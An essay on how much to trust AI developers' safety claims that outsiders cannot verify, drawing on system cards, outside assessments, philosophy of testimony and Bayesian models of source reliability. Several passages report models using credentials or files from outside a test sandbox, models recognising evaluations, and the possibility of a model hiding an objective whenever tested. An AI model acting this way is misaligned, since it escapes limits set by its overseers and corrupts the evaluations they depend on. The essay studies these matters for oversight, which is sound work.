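# How much to discount AI developers' safety claims that outsiders cannot check

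## What developers claim about safety and why outsiders often cannot check it

Companies that build large AI models also supply most of what the public knows about those models' risks, as ETV Bharat noted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Much of this information appears in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report capabilities, tests and safeguards. More appears in launch posts, risk reports, investor filings and executives' social media posts. A safety claim is any statement in these places that a model, a safeguard or an internal process is safe or works as described.

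A developer that concludes its model is safe enough to release is an interested party, meaning that it gains if people believe the claim, whether or not it is true. The developer earns money when people use the model, and it also holds the evidence that could settle the matter. The sums are large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

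### Four kinds of claim

"Safe enough to release" is really a bundle of smaller claims, and different evidence would prove each of them wrong.

Developers sometimes claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stricter safeguards in Fable. The company judged that this model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Part of the evidence came from expert teams who used the model on hard scientific tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz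 agreed with the judgement but complained that Anthropic had not explained what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold. Readers of the card can therefore see the scores, but not the submissions or the rule Anthropic used to reach its judgement.

Developers also claim that their safeguards work. Fable carries classifiers, which are filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and described the new safeguards as equally robust. Customers can notice that the model refuses less often, but they cannot tell whether a determined attacker still fails, because they do not see the attacks that Anthropic tried. The claim matters because Anthropic's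 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's safeguards as the reason the company can offer the model to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

A developer can truthfully claim to have followed its safety process and still reach a false conclusion, because the process can miss something. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an account of how it had assessed Astra under its Preparedness Framework, a public policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Outsiders can read these conditions, but they cannot see how hard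 the testers pushed the model or how staff settled borderline cases.

The last kind of claim is that the developer had an incident and has contained it. In a post of November 13, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had hardened its test environments "in response to our own incidents". It had also temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and had added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection, as Caroline Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. To check this, an outsider would need records from before and after the change. Claims that no incident took place are even harder to check. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the training of the company's next generation of models from November to January, he wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost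 Greece's *Anthropic*. Nobody outside the company can search its records to confirm this.

### What blocks checking

A claim is unverifiable if the reader cannot check it with the access and evidence available when deciding how much to trust it. An on-site inspector may be able to check a claim that a newspaper reader cannot, and a claim that nobody can check now may be easy to check in a few months.

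The most basic obstacle is that developers keep the weights of their leading models private. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does. Without them, outsiders can do little more than send requests to the finished product and read its answers. Audrey Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can confirm that the system in a published assessment is the one in use, or that the transcript is complete. Tang contrasts this with proprietary operating systems, where each component normally has a hash value, a short digital fingerprint that others can compare.

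Developers withhold test sets too. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used difficult requests drawn from real customer traffic and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Without those requests, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or judge how difficult they were. Developers have a good reason to keep them secret, because a model may score well by recognising requests that have leaked into its training data, a problem Sweta Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic acknowledged in its November post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", an eval being a test of this sort.

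Some claims depend on models that the public has never used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speed-up came from internal models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, but METR arrived at 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

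Days later, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it believed internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. The day after the release, it disclosed in an update to its share-sale filing that it had determined it met the research threshold in its safety framework, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns progress over time. Mowshowitz thinks the current model had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders who had only the system card could not tell whether it had.

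Outsiders also often lack access to internal logs, messages and interviews, and outside assessors face the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its safety work from inside. One of them, Apollo Research, disclosed that OpenAI could withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. The article also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

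METR had far more access at Anthropic, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* also rightly warns that protecting technical details differs from protecting a company from embarrassment. Outsiders cannot tell from a redaction which of these motives was behind it.

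More access would remove or at least shrink all of these obstacles. It would help less with the remaining one, which is that some properties leave no trace in a model's behaviour under test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) set out the problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. If a model has a hidden objective and suppresses it whenever it is evaluated, its test record will match that of a model with no hidden objective, however long the test runs. This difficulty arises only in showing that something is absent. A single success proves that a model can do something, and they accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a capability is present or for measuring bias. They call a claim "fragile" when independent parties cannot reproducibly check it, or when the evidence does not support the step to the conclusion, though a fragile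 claim may still be true.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a claim that is hard for outsiders to check, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Among the limitations the company lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which complicates results from November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The fall may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. The percentages alone do not separate these explanations, which is partly why Anthropic also uses external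 testing, monitoring during training and study of the model's internals.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and discount

A reader who cannot check a claim still has to decide how far it should change their mind. Most readers already have some opinion about a new model before its developer speaks, based on earlier models and perhaps independent tests of similar ones. The probability they give to something before hearing the claim is called the prior.

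How much a safety claim should raise confidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the developer would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. If the developer would make the same claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the claim carries no information. The clean test record of the model with a hidden objective is uninformative for the same reason, because a model without one would have produced the same record.

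The discount is how much less a claim moves the reader from the prior than the same claim would if it came from a competent speaker with no stake. It does not change the prior itself. Someone who thought a model was probably harmless, and then decides that the developer's assurance is worthless, should still think the model is probably harmless, because a worthless assurance is not evidence of danger. Proof that the developer had lied would be new evidence, which the reader would have to weigh separately.

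### Two errors and what they cost

Taking a developer's self-report at face value ignores that the developer has a stake in it and can make mistakes. Dismissing the report because of who wrote it is also an error, since it ignores what the report says and how easily the developer could have made the same claims if they were false.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, along with extensive non-public data, and asked for a review of the part on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who accepted everything in that part of the report would have missed the possible threshold crossing, while readers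 who rejected it all would have dismissed a conclusion about risk that informed reviewers endorsed.

For a regulator, believing a false safety claim is usually worse than dismissing a true one. If an official wrongly accepts that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer will release it without the safeguards that the capability should have triggered, and it may harm people who never chose to use it. But an official who ignores every self-report cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and will send a small staff of inspectors to the wrong companies.

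The balance is different for a customer. A bank that believes a false claim about a safeguard may face leaked data or trouble with its own regulator. But a bank that believes no safety claims has no reason to prefer a developer that publishes detailed tests over one that publishes none, and it may go without a useful tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries, but also that the lack of outside scrutiny makes it harder to use AI confidently where the stakes are high.

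The harm to researchers is less visible. A researcher who repeats a developer's figure as an established finding may stop looking for the problem it hides, and others will then cite that researcher for the figure. But most frontier research happens inside the companies, so a researcher who refuses all company data will have no data on some questions, including how quickly unreleased models are improving.

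### An example to carry forward

Suppose a developer releases a new model and states in the system card that the model cannot guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Before reading the card, the reader thought there was an 80% chance that this was true, based on what similar models could do. The developer has published no test questions, transcripts or weights, and the reader has to decide now how much to trust the claim.

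The claim could be false without anyone lying. The developer's staff may have tested for the capability, failed to elicit it, and sincerely reported that it was absent. Or they may have had doubts and left them out of the card, and the reader would see the same sentence. The reader should stay at 80% confidence if the developer would have published that sentence whether or not it was true, and should be almost certain if the developer would publish it only when true. Real developers fall somewhere in between, so the reader's confidence should depend on how often a developer in this position would make the same statement about a model that does have the capability.

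## Whether a speaker's stake cancels the usual reason to believe them

People believe most of what others tell them without checking it, and could hardly manage otherwise. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. They disagree about whether a listener needs a positive reason to trust a speaker or may trust anyone they have no reason to doubt. A developer's stake in its safety claims matters on either view, though in different ways.

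### Two views of testimony

In *Of Miracles*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts, and that most people remember tolerably well, lean towards the truth and feel ashamed when caught in a lie. He also listed circumstances that may "diminish or destroy" the force of testimony, such as when witnesses contradict each other, hesitate, insist too strongly or have "an interest in what they affirm".

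Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), opposed the thesis that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. Kourken Michaelian explains in *In defence of gullibility* (2010) that she requires the hearer to have grounds for trusting the particular speaker, but not to show that testimony in general is reliable.

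Her version avoids a difficulty with Hume's, which is that nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that people generally tell the truth. Alvin Goldman wrote in *Experts* (2001) that this difficulty helped lead C. A. J. Coady, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley to allow believing others by default. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, had already described an innate tendency to accept what others tell us. According to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, he thought that the tendency has no limit in children and that adults learn to resist it. Burge made the stronger claim that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so", and that this entitlement does not rest on experience.

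Goldman doubts that anyone needs to go so far. A young child mostly hears people talk about things they can both see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and so may gather good evidence early on that speakers know what they are talking about. That evidence would not carry over easily to a system card, because readers cannot see what the developer is describing.

The two views differ little once the speaker has a stake. Hume counts an interest among the circumstances that weaken testimony. Fricker holds that a common reason to trust a stranger is that they have no motive to mislead, and a stake removes that reason. Burge holds that we are entitled to believe what we are told unless stronger reasons override that entitlement, and a stake may be one of them. Goldman concludes that a listener need not settle the underlying dispute, because on any of these views evidence about the speaker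 can strengthen or defeat the reason to believe.

Fricker's and Burge's views still differ when a company is new and has no history. On Fricker's view, readers aren't justified in believing its first system card until they find grounds for trusting it. On Burge's view, they are entitled to believe it from the start, and the question is whether the company's stake is a good enough reason to stop. Not every stake can be enough, because doctors, mechanics and job applicants all gain when others believe them, and an entitlement that lapsed in all those cases would cover very little. The stake has to be substantial and bear on the statement in question. A developer has that kind of stake in the claim that its model is safe to sell, but not in the release date on the same card.

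Michaelian objects, based on psychological research on lie detection, that watching speakers for signs of untrustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. This is a reason not to rely on whether a launch post sounds sincere, especially since companies can pay for good writing. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who similarly warns that demeanour is a poor guide wherever people can sell it at a high price. But readers can learn about a speaker's stake without being good at spotting liars, because revenue and share sales are matters of record.

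### A reason to ignore a claim, or a reason to reverse it

Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears someone nearby call out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has reason to believe the descriptions, but then looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions are now worthless as evidence, though the driver has not learned that the cars were some other colour.

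Epistemologists call a discovery like this an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a claim without supporting the opposite. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a photograph showing that a car is blue when the speaker said it was red.

A developer's financial interest undercuts its safety claim, meaning that it weakens the reason to believe the claim without giving a reason to believe the opposite. If a developer earns money when people believe its model cannot help make a pathogen, that is no evidence about what the model can do. A transcript in which the model gives that help would rebut the claim. The stake alone would count against the claim only if the developer were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. A compulsive liar is like that, so a listener could learn from him by believing the opposite of what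 he says. But a developer with a safe model has the same commercial reason to call it safe as a developer with a dangerous one, and runs less risk in doing so.

An assurance is sometimes a bad sign. If companies deny leaks only after reporters ask about them, denials will tend to accompany real leaks. But the reason for suspicion is that reporters asked, and it would hold even if the company had nothing to gain from the denial.

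A developer has seen more of its model than anyone else has, so comparing it to a blindfolded man who cannot see the cars on the road exaggerates how much its stake weakens its testimony. The stake makes what the developer publishes a less reliable guide to what its staff know, which in Hume's terms usually diminishes the force of the testimony. It destroys that force only if the developer would have published the same claim whatever its staff had found.

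Hume also thought that testimony loses force as the reported fact becomes more unusual. When someone told him of a miracle, he asked whether it was more probable that the speaker should "either deceive or be deceived" or that the event had happened. By that test, a developer deserves more belief when it says that a small model cannot design a pathogen than when it says that no attacker will ever get past a large model's safeguards, even though its stake in both claims may be the same.

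### Which evidence about the speaker remains usable

Goldman's paper considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are still available in some form when outsiders cannot check the claim, but most are weaker.

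An argument can convince a listener directly if the listener can see that its premises are true and that they support the conclusion. An unverifiable claim depends on at least one premise that the listener cannot check. Goldman thinks a listener can still learn something from how a debate goes, because an expert who answers every objection while her rival answers none probably knows more. This helps less with developers, who choose which critics to answer and hold most of the data needed for an answer.

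Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the people agreeing could have disagreed. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. He shows that the point also applies to people who are less slavish. If a commentator endorses 80% of a developer's true claims and 80% of its false ones, the endorsement is no evidence that a claim is true, even though the commentator sometimes dissents. If the commentator endorsed only 40% of the false claims, an endorsement would double the odds that a claim was true.

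Newspapers that repeat a system card add little independent evidence, much like the guru's followers. METR adds more, because it examined Anthropic's non-public data and was prepared to disagree with the company about its warning threshold. Agreement from other developers is harder to weigh. They have evidence of their own, but they also have the same stake, and Goldman warns that outsiders struggle to value agreement within a field when the whole field shares a bias.

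Credentials show whether a developer's staff know their subject, which few people doubt, but they are much weaker evidence that the staff are being candid about safety. Readers also cannot look for the equivalent of a medical licence, because OpenAI has said that standards for outside safety assessments do not exist yet.

Interests are often the easiest of these to find out about. Goldman mentions a study in which company-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions much less often than nonprofit-sponsored ones. But he uses interests mainly to choose between two speakers when only one has a reason to mislead. Every AI developer has such a reason, so their stake justifies discounting all their claims somewhat, but doesn't show whose to discount most. Critics can have stakes too. A rival company gains from doubts about a competitor's model, and an auditing firm gains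 from doubts about any company's model.

Goldman suggests that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, and his explanation applies to claims that nobody can check yet. An ordinary person in 2000 could not tell whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. If someone's predictions keep coming true, listeners can infer that the person has expertise, even if they never understand it.

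Safety claims are easier to refute than to confirm. A researcher may show next month that a model can do what its developer said it could not, but no single event will show everyone that it cannot. Many safety claims also answer a yes-or-no question, which a developer can get right by luck. A developer that called every model harmless would be right every time until it built a harmful one. Goldman is more impressed by correct answers to questions with countless possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon. The closest equivalent in a system card is a precise figure that outsiders can later measure themselves.

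### Is it ad hominem to mention the money?

Pointing to a developer's interests could be called an ad hominem argument, one that attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Textbooks often list such arguments as fallacies, but Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote several books on bias and fallacies, held that they are sometimes reasonable. Whether one is reasonable here depends on whether the developer is offering an argument or only its word.

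When Anthropic describes Fable's new safeguards as equally robust, its word is most of the evidence readers have. Facts about the speaker then affect how good that evidence is, which is why a lawyer may ask expert witnesses who is paying them to testify.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model with a hidden objective could produce the same test record as a model without one. Readers can work through this argument themselves, so they don't have to trust Seth and Sankarapu. The argument would be just as good if the two sold inspection services, and rejecting it for that reason would be an ad hominem fallacy.

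System cards usually mix testimony and argument. In Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its CB-2 threshold, readers have to take the graders' scores on trust, but they can judge for themselves whether those scores support the conclusion. The discount should apply to the scores. Anthropic's valuation has no bearing on whether the inference from them is sound, so a reader who finds it weak should say what is wrong with it, as Mowshowitz did.

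A developer's stake matters a little even when every premise is public, because the developer chooses which facts to publish. A reader can accept the argument and still reasonably wonder what the developer left out.

### Lying and sincere bias

Goldman points out that interests also distort the opinions of sincere people, so saying that a speaker has a stake need not accuse them of lying. His example is an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain type of lawsuit. Her reputation as a defence witness depends on strong testimony, and this may affect what she believes as well as what she says.

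Hume described a similar range of cases among people who report miracles. One person imagines he sees what is not there. Another knows his story is false but persists "with the best intentions in the world", because he thinks it serves a holy cause. Others act from vanity or self-interest. The well-meaning liar shows that a stake need not be financial. If a developer's staff believe the world is safer with their company in the lead, they have a reason to reassure the public apart from any shares they own.

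Sincere bias could enter a safety test at many points. Staff might stop looking for a dangerous capability once early results were reassuring, or settle most borderline cases in the model's favour. Each decision might seem reasonable to the person who made it, and the developer would then honestly report the outcome in the system card. The effect on a reader resembles that of a lie, because in both cases the developer says the model is safe when it is not. The possibility of either therefore lowers the weight of the claim.

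The distinction between lying and sincere error matters more when a reader looks for reassurance. Evidence that a company's researchers are honest makes lying less likely, but honest people can be biased. The prospect of punishment may deter a liar, but it has less effect on people who believe they have nothing to hide. Outside testing can expose both lies and honest mistakes. A developer who is sincerely mistaken has less reason than a lying one to resist testing, and may change its mind when it sees the results.

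### A proposal to treat unchallenged claims as provisional

Keivan Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that researchers treat every unchallenged safety claim as a possible single point of failure, and treat results as "strictly provisional" until they have survived hostile scrutiny, including attempts by other teams to break them. His reason is that safety researchers have to show that something will not happen, and that false confidence could be catastrophic. He therefore thinks the evidence required should increase with the severity and irreversibility of the harm.

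Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how often such scrutiny happens. None cited an attempt by outsiders to replicate, audit or attack its main result, although nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers and a single coder cannot establish a rate for the whole field. Navaie calls the figures indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

His rule is less strict in practice than it first appears. Researchers doing exploratory work mainly have to label their conjectures. The full requirements apply to claims used to justify deployment or governance decisions, which would include the main claims in a system card. Developers could also satisfy the rule by sharing dangerous or commercially sensitive material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms instead of publishing it.

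Navaie concedes much of the case against strict requirements. Documentation and outside replication take time and money, and a company that accepted this burden alone would fall behind competitors that did not. Well-funded laboratories could bear it more easily than small research groups. The requirements might also discourage exploratory research, and nobody has yet shown that work that meets them is more reliable.

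Some claims could also remain provisional forever. If a model can hide an objective whenever someone tests it, even hostile testers cannot rule that objective out. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, and he aims to make claims auditable without certifying that systems are safe. But if readers called every uncertain claim "provisional", the label would not distinguish a claim that had survived a year of attacks from one that nobody had examined.

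The rule is better guidance on what researchers may build on than on what anyone should believe in the meantime. A researcher who follows it would not cite the developer's sentence about pathogens as an established result. But a regulator or a bank may have been 80% confident in the claim before opening the system card and have to act this month. The rule does not specify how much the sentence should raise that figure.

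## How to calculate what an uncheckable claim is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, can supply the missing number. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a statement is true with the chance that it is false. A reader who is 80% confident that a model cannot guide an untrained person through making a pathogen has odds of 4 to 1. The update is a single multiplication:

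*odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio*

The reader needs two estimates to get the ratio. Suppose the developer would publish its sentence about pathogens 95% of the time if it were true, since a cautious lawyer might occasionally remove it, and 50% of the time if it were false. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9. This raises the odds from 4:1 to 7.6:1, a probability of about 88%.

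Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models that look like this one before the developer says anything, 800 lack the capability and 200 have it. Developers publish the sentence for 760 of the 800 and 100 of the 200. A reader who sees the sentence is therefore looking at one of 860 models, 760 of which lack the capability.

The result depends mostly on the false-claim rate, which is how often the developer would publish the sentence if the model did have the capability. If that rate were 95%, the same as the rate for true claims, the ratio of the two would be 1 and the reader would stay at 80%. If it were 5%, the ratio would be 19, the odds would rise to 76 to 1, and the reader would be about 99% confident. The rate for true claims matters much less. Lowering it from 95% to 80%, with the false-claim rate still at 50%, only reduces the reader's confidence from 88% to 86%.

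A false-claim rate of 50% can arise with little dishonesty. Imagine 100 models that have the capability. The developer's tests might miss it in 40 of them, and in another 10 the staff might find it and publish the reassuring sentence anyway. Proof that the staff were candid would remove those 10 false claims and raise the reader's confidence from 88% to 90%. Perfect tests would raise it to 96%, because even if the staff still hid one finding in every six, as before, the false-claim rate would fall to 17%. On these figures, an outsider should care more about how good the tests were, including how much time the testers had, than about whether the staff seem honest.

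It is better to record the discount as two ratios, one for the developer and one for a competent speaker with no stake. A percentage discount depends on where the reader began. Suppose the disinterested speaker would have a ratio of 19, compared with the developer's 1.9. A reader who started at 80% would reach 99% on the disinterested speaker's word and 88% on the developer's, so the developer's claim would move the reader 55% less, counted in percentage points. A reader who started at 20% would reach 83% and 32%, which is a discount of about 80%.

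### When a claim counts against itself

Even a full discount only returns the reader to the prior of 80%. Dropping to 50% would require a ratio of 0.25, meaning the developer publishes the sentence four times as often when it is false as when it is true. Since the developer can publish it at most 100% of the time when it is false, it would have to leave the sentence out for at least three-quarters of its harmless models. That is hard to believe of a sentence that routinely appears in system cards. If the developer publishes it for 95% of its harmless models, the ratio cannot fall below 0.95, and the reader's estimate cannot fall below 79%.

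A safety claim that a company makes only on special occasions can be evidence against itself. Suppose a developer sometimes issues a separate notice that a safeguard is intact. Because complaints tend to prompt the notice, it appears in 5% of the weeks when the safeguard is intact and 20% of the weeks when it is broken. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so a reader who was 80% confident in the safeguard should be 50% confident after seeing the notice.

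### Estimating the speaker and the claim together

So far the false-claim rate has been a fixed number, but most readers are unsure how reliable a developer is. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) treats reliability as a second unknown. Its model was meant for scientific instruments, but other researchers have since applied it to human witnesses. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source says "yes" with some fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true. The reader starts with one probability that the claim is true and another that the source is reliable, and updates both after a report.

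Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is reliable, and that an unreliable developer would publish the sentence about pathogens 95% of the time, whether or not it is true. If the sentence is true, the probability that the reader will see it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.975. If it is false, only an unreliable developer would publish it, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.05, which raises the reader's confidence in the sentence from 80% to 89%.

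The claim also slightly lowers the reader's trust in the developer, from 50% to 46%. A reliable developer would have published it only if it was true, which the reader thought 80% likely, while an unreliable one would have published it 95% of the time. In this model, a claim raises trust only if the reader already thought it more likely to be true than an unreliable developer was to publish it. An unreliable developer with a strong motive to reassure will probably do so whether or not the claim is true, so an ordinary reassurance does not raise the reader's trust.

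An implausible claim damages the speaker's credibility much more. Suppose the developer says no attacker will ever get past its safeguards, and the reader gives this a 10% chance. A reliable developer would make this claim 10% of the time and an unreliable one 95% of the time. After hearing it, the reader should cut their trust in the developer from 50% to just under 10%. Their belief in the claim still rises, from 10% to 19%, because there is a small chance that the developer is reliable and right. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes the same point about witnesses in general, who can lose credibility through a report and still confirm it substantially.

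She also makes an exception for reports that were very improbable beforehand only because they are so specific. A witness who reports the winning number in a fair lottery, for example, loses no credibility. Most figures in a system card are like this. Nobody would have predicted that Mythos 5.2 would use outside credentials or files in exactly 3.1% of scenarios, but Anthropic does not become less trustworthy for reporting that number, because a careless or dishonest developer would have had a reason to report zero but no special reason to report 3.1%.

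People seem to reason roughly this way without training. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed participants claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and attributed them to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants trusted speakers less after unexpected claims, and a speaker's reliability affected how much a claim persuaded them.

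Collins and colleagues also describe a model by Olsson and Angere in which a source's reliability ranges from always right to always wrong. A reader who uses it may come to treat a claim as evidence for its opposite. That makes sense when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another and earns more on the worse one. A developer does not gain more from false reassurances than from true ones, so Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which the worst source is merely uninformative, usually suits safety claims better. Another drawback of Olsson and Angere's model is that simulated groups who reason with it typically split into opposed camps, according to Collins and colleagues.

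Milder disagreement about sources can produce a similar split. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that Bayesian reasoners can polarise just because they began with different views of how reliable their sources were. Suppose two readers are both 80% confident that a model is safe, and then its developer says that it is safe and a critic says that it is not. Each reader gives a ratio of 10 to the source they trust and 1.1 to the other. The one who trusts the developer ends at 97%, and the one who trusts the critic ends at 31%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and if they write down their ratios, they can at least see that they disagree about the speakers and not about the model.

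Each claim needs its own false-claim rate, because a single reliability score for each developer would be too crude. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* (McGrew and McGrew, 2012) warns that using a single factor for each witness pushes people towards either extreme scepticism or excessive confidence, because it ignores the circumstances in which the witness speaks. A developer may be very unlikely to misreport a benchmark score that others can reproduce, but quite likely to miss a biological capability that is hard to elicit.

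Estimating trust from plausibility is also partly circular, because the reader judges the developer by the reader's own opinion. A reader who wrongly thinks a result is impossible will trust a developer less for truthfully reporting it. Where a record exists, readers can avoid this by checking the developer's past promises against what happened.

### Why ten claims are not ten pieces of evidence

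A developer may repeat the same assurance in a system card, a launch post, a risk report and several interviews. These statements count as separate evidence only if each could be wrong for its own reasons. When they all rest on the same tests by the same staff, one mistake makes all of them false. Treating ten such statements as separate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would wrongly raise a reader's confidence from 80% to more than 99.9%.

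In Bovens and Hartmann's model, repetition adds little. With the figures above, the first claim raised the reader's confidence to 89.1%. A second claim from the same developer raises it to 89.4%, and a tenth to 91.4%. If the second claim came instead from an equally doubtful but independent source, it would raise the reader's confidence to 94.4%.

They prove that consulting two independent sources is not always better than consulting one source twice. If a source is probably unreliable, and an unreliable source would seldom say "yes", then two yeses from the same source are good evidence that it is reliable. This exception applies exactly when the chance that the source is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable source says "no", exceeds one half. For the developer in the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, so it does not apply.

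Even the small gain from repetition is probably an overestimate. Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable source chooses each answer independently at random, so a long run of yeses from it would be slightly surprising. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) criticises this assumption and shows that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. A developer that is unreliable because it wants to reassure people is biased in this way. If it would say "safe" every time, the ratio stays at 2 however often it repeats the claim, and the reader's confidence never rises above 89%.

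A second claim can undo some of the first one's effect. Suppose a reader gives a new kind of safeguard a 50% chance of working well, and the developer a 50% chance of being reliable. The reader expects a perfect test result 30% of the time if the safeguard works well and 10% of the time if it does not, but expects an unreliable developer to report one 90% of the time either way. The developer reports that no test attack succeeded in cybersecurity. The reader's belief in the safeguard rises from 50% to 55%, and trust in the developer drops from 50% to 18%. Then the developer reports a perfect result in biology as well. Belief in the safeguard falls to 52%, and trust in the developer drops to 6%. The reader is now nearly sure that the developer is unreliable, so more perfect reports would bring the belief in the safeguard back towards 50%.

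A reader who is confident in each of several different claims should be less confident that all of them are true. Suppose a system card lists ten dangerous capabilities that a model lacks, and the reader is 88% confident of each. If the ten claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only 28%. They are usually not independent, because one weakness in the developer's methods could affect several tests. This dependence makes it more likely that all ten are true, but also more likely that several are false together.

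Sources in different organisations can share weaknesses too. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of three economists who each predict a crash and turn out to work for the same company. In the paper's experiments, participants lost some trust in a source after one unlikely report, regained it as others agreed, and lost it again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school. By the same reasoning, a second AI developer's agreement is worth less if both developers used the same test questions.

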